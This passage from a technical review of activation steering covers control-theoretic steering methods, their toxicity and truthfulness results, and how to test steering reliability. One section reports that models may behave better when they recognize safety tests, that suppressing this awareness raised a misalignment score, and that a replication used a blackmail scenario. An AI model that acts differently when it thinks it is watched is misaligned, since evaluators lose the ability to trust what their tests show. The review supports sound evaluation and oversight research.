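δ is the deviation from the path, and Φ is the product of the controlled layers' matrices, each equal to A − K. ε arises because the path joins average activations, which no single prompt produces. L is an upper bound on a layer's curvature. The deviation stays small if the controlled layers shrink it faster than the bracketed terms add to it.

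In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the deviation stayed within the limit at every layer. The limit became looser for adversarial prompts and for Japanese prompts steered toward a code reference, though the deviation remained stable. The limit isn't strictly guaranteed, because the values of L came from the largest curvature seen in sampled runs. The proof also assumes a controller that responds to the whole deviation, while the steering formula uses only the part along vₖ. The proof covers the activations in a single forward pass, not the text the model then writes.

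### Results and costs

The toxicity test used 1,000 prompts from a standard collection, repeated five times, and a classifier to label the continuations. The truthfulness score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The table also reports two measures of side effects. Perplexity measures how improbable the generated text is under another language model, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each cell shows the value without steering, then with it.

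| Model | Toxic continuations (%) | Perplexity in the toxicity test | Truthfulness score | MMLU with truthfulness steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40 → 0.04 | 8.9 → 11.9 | 40 → 58 | 30 → 30 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 → 0.18 | 9.0 → 12.3 | 49 → 68 | 52 → 49 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40 → 0.12 | 9.0 → 22.4 | 42 → 61 | 68 → 65 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 → 0.12 | 6.7 → 8.4 | 46 → 64 | 65 → 65 |
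| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 → 0.12 | 8.3 → 9.0 | 53 → 76 | 79 → 72 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 → 0.22 | 8.6 → 8.8 | 55 → 85 | 83 → 75 |

Toxicity fell at least 17-fold in these models, but only fivefold in Llama-3.1-70B, from 5.64% to 1.12%. The side effects also varied across models. Perplexity more than doubled in Qwen-2.5-3B, for reasons Skifstad and colleagues could not identify, and truthfulness steering lowered the MMLU scores of the two largest Qwen models in the table by about seven points. The extra matrix multiplications also slowed Llama-3-8B from 47 to 34 tokens per second.

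The toxicity result is good evidence of transfer on average. Vectors from the original collection also worked on a separate set of online comments, where the toxic share fell from 7.2% to 0.24% in Llama-3-8B. Steering also can't have made many harmless continuations toxic. If 0.12% of continuations are toxic after steering, at most 0.12% can have changed from harmless to toxic.

The truthfulness result doesn't support the same inference. In Llama-3-8B, the share of true answers rose from 47% to 66%, which could mean that 19% of answers improved and none got worse, or that 29% improved and 10% got worse. The vectors also came from the multiple-choice version of the benchmark, which has the same questions as the test version, so this experiment is weaker evidence about new questions.

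Skifstad and colleagues also built a simpler feedback controller that uses the same targets but no Jacobians, so comparing the two tests whether the propagation model adds anything to feedback. With both at their best settings, the Jacobian-based controller left less toxicity in most language models. In a separate test on highly toxic prompts, the simpler controller reduced toxicity more at moderate values of λ, but its text became incoherent at high values. Results were mixed at settings that produced a similar variety of word pairs. In Llama-3-8B, the Jacobian-based controller left 1.3% of continuations toxic and the simpler one 2.7%, with about equal variety. In Gemma-2-9B, the simpler controller left 1.0% toxic and the Jacobian-based one 1.5%, and the simpler one's text had more variety. Measured Jacobians seem to help mainly when the target is far away, and not in every language model.

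### PID steering and first-order steering

Nguyen and colleagues also describe steering in terms of control theory, but their method uses feedback in a more limited sense. They treat the difference of means r(k) at layer k as an error to eliminate. Ordinary steering then counts as proportional control, because it adds a fixed multiple of the current error. Their PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller adds

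u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

The integral term, with K_i, accumulates past errors. The derivative term, with K_d, responds to the latest change in the error and damps overshooting.

Proportional steering alone can't fully remove the error caused by a constant disturbance. Suppose that proportional steering halves the error at each layer, and each layer then adds a disturbance of 0.2. The error settles at 0.4, because halving 0.4 and adding 0.2 gives 0.4 again. An integral term keeps growing until it cancels the disturbance.

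The theory behind PID steering describes each layer with one average Jacobian and treats differences between inputs as part of the disturbance. The integral term can remove the part of the disturbance that shifts the dataset's average, but not the differences around that average, because Nguyen and colleagues compute all the steering vectors in advance from dataset means and apply them unchanged to new prompts. Skifstad and colleagues point out that this makes the method open-loop in use, meaning that the steering vectors aren't adjusted using measurements from the new prompt.

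In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, PID steering reduced toxicity from 4.17% to 0.51% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% in Llama-3-8B. The best comparable method reached 0.68% and 1.21%, so the two methods differed by about one standard deviation or less. MMLU fell by 1.8 points in Gemma and 0.8 in Llama. When Skifstad and colleagues tried PID steering on Qwen-2.5-14B, toxicity was 3.5%, no better than the 3.3% without steering.

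*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) instead derives a steering vector from a change to the weights. It fine-tunes a model with small adapters (low-rank additions to the weight matrices) and multiplies each adapter by a strength s. The derivative of a layer's activation with respect to s at s = 0 is the shift that the adapters begin to produce on a given input. Averaging this derivative over many prompts gives the steering vector.

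In the theory, this step has two sources of error. Curvature makes the true shift depart from a straight line as s grows. The derivative on each input also differs from the average, with a mean squared difference of at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between activations in the dataset and Q limits how fast the derivative changes with the activation. Halving L therefore quarters this limit. Kunda and colleagues add correction terms when they combine adapters and choose the size of these terms partly to reduce both errors, so their procedure explicitly penalizes variation between inputs. But the limits apply to activations at the layer of intervention and don't account for how later layers process the shift.

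They tested three styles of answer (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language), alone and in every combination. On average, the requested style appeared in 46.4% of cases, compared with 30.3% for the best other steering method. Most of the advantage came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the margin over the best other method was 39 percentage points, compared with 3 in Mistral-7B and less than 1 in Gemma-4-E2B. The combined adapters themselves reached 79.9%, but they changed every layer, whereas the vectors were applied at only one, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to linearization.

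Measuring the Jacobian on the input being steered takes more compute. *FishBack* (2026) does this once, at the starting activation, using about 280 partial forward passes, and then takes 30 small steering steps. Recomputing the Jacobian at every step took about 30 times more compute and was less accurate, because errors in the repeated estimates outweighed the benefit of keeping the Jacobian up to date.

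| Method | What it assumes about propagation | What it measures on a new input |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steering vector | Later layers respond alike on all inputs | Nothing |
| PID steering | One average Jacobian per layer, with differences between inputs as a disturbance | Nothing |
| First-order steering | Fine-tuning shifts activations almost linearly and similarly on all inputs | Nothing |
| LQR feedback | One Jacobian per layer, taken at average activations | Position along the steering direction at each layer |
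| *FishBack* | The input's own Jacobian stays valid during steering | The Jacobian at the starting activation |

### Steering in developers' safety evaluations

Developers already use steering where errors matter. A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better in the test than in use, so Anthropic has tried to suppress that recognition by steering. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes this work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model had become more aware of evaluations, and sparse-autoencoder features related to evaluations had become more active, during the later stages of training. Anthropic's researchers steered along those features. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, subtracting an evaluation-awareness vector raised a misalignment score from 0% to 8%.

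Anthropic repeated the approach in 2026. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* quotes its report that inhibiting such representations in Claude Opus 4.6 had modest effects across a range of behavioural evaluations. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that, for Claude Mythos Preview, the company looked for unspoken awareness in the activations and studied the effect of suppressing it. Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough to find this awareness. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that awareness of evaluations is significant and not always put into words.

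The 8% figure can be read as the model's true rate of misbehaviour only if the vector removes awareness on every prompt and does nothing else. If it worked on two thirds of the prompts, and the model misbehaved only on those, the true rate would be 12%. The vector might also cause misbehaviour by disrupting the model in some unrelated way, and a replication gives reason to worry about this. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute applied Anthropic's method to the open model GLM-5, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. According to gentic.news, control vectors changed behaviour as much as the vectors designed to suppress evaluation awareness did. The team tested mathematics and tool use to check that steering hadn't crippled the model, but passing such tests doesn't show that the intended concept caused a change in behaviour.

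Models may also detect the steering itself. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* points out that an evaluator can't rule out that this detection changed the model's behaviour, though detection alone doesn't prove that it did.

Steering has also been part of a released product. *Behold Mythos!* reports that when Claude Fable 5 first came out, Anthropic's safeguards could limit its help with building advanced AI without telling users, using methods that included steering vectors. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that, after strong criticism, Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours and now visibly switches such requests to an older model.

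### Testing an intervention before relying on it

A vector with a larger average effect can also reverse the intended effect on more inputs. If effects are normally distributed, a vector with a mean effect of 3 and a standard deviation of 3 reverses the effect on 16% of inputs, while one with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 does so on 2%. The second is usually better for reliable control. A test should therefore report the share of inputs with reversed effects and the worst few percent of effects, separately for each kind of prompt the system will receive. It also needs enough prompts to find rare failures. If the effect reverses on none of 300 randomly chosen prompts, the true reversal rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

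The same test should include control vectors of the same length, since otherwise a general disturbance could be mistaken for a specific effect. It should also measure side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) looks for warning signs before steering, such as how crowded the surrounding feature directions are. It starts from the same first-order formula, with the activation of another feature in place of m.

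Choosing the strength separately for each input removes some of the spread. The simplest rule, from *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), makes the push a fixed fraction of the current activation's length, which allows for the way normalization weakens a push to a long stream. Other methods use more information about the input:

- CAST decides for each input whether to steer at all, and MERA scales the push by the activation's distance from the boundary between two classes, as *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) explains.
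- *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) weakens steering on prompts unlike those used to build the vector, and turns it off for the most unusual ones.
- A method described in *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compares the next-token probabilities with and without a trial push, and steers weakly where the difference is small.

These rules control how hard to push, but a suitable size is no help if the direction is wrong. The first-order formula supplies a sign as well. To change m by a target amount, set

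α(x) = target / (g(x)·v)

In the earlier example, g(x)·v was 0.8 on input A and −0.3 on input B. For a target of 1, the strengths are 1.25 and −3.3, so the vector must be subtracted on B. The strength on B is also nearly three times as large, which makes the formula less reliable there. When g(x)·v is close to zero, the required strength becomes very large, and it is safer to leave the input alone or use another vector. The experimenter must also be able to differentiate m, which is easy for the logits of two answers but hard for a quality such as honesty in a long reply.

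Running the model at both +α and −α shows whether the first-order prediction still holds at that strength. Half the difference between the two results estimates the linear part of the effect. Their average, minus the unsteered result, estimates the curved part. Suppose m is 0 without steering, 0.5 at α = 1 and −1.1 at α = −1. The linear part is then 0.8 and the curved part is −0.3. If higher-order terms are negligible, the effect at α = 2 is 2 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.3 = 0.4, which is less than at α = 1. At α = 3 it is −0.3, so tripling the strength would reverse the effect.

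Azizi and colleagues reduced this curvature by removing the steering vector's component along the directions of sharpest curvature. The new vector had a cosine similarity above 0.974 with the original, but the curvature along it was lower by a median factor of 4 across 36 conditions, and by up to a factor of 12. Steering along the sharp directions alone produced the opposite of the intended behaviour in 53% to 100% of cases.

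All of these checks concern a single forward pass, but one changed token can alter the rest of a generated reply. If a controller's small errors change the chosen token only 1% of the time, a 100-token reply has a 63% chance of at least one change. Skifstad and colleagues' controller measures the activations again at each new token, so it can keep steering after the text changes, but its error limit doesn't determine which text the model generates. A reliable test therefore requires generating replies of the full intended length, several times for each prompt, and counting those that fail.
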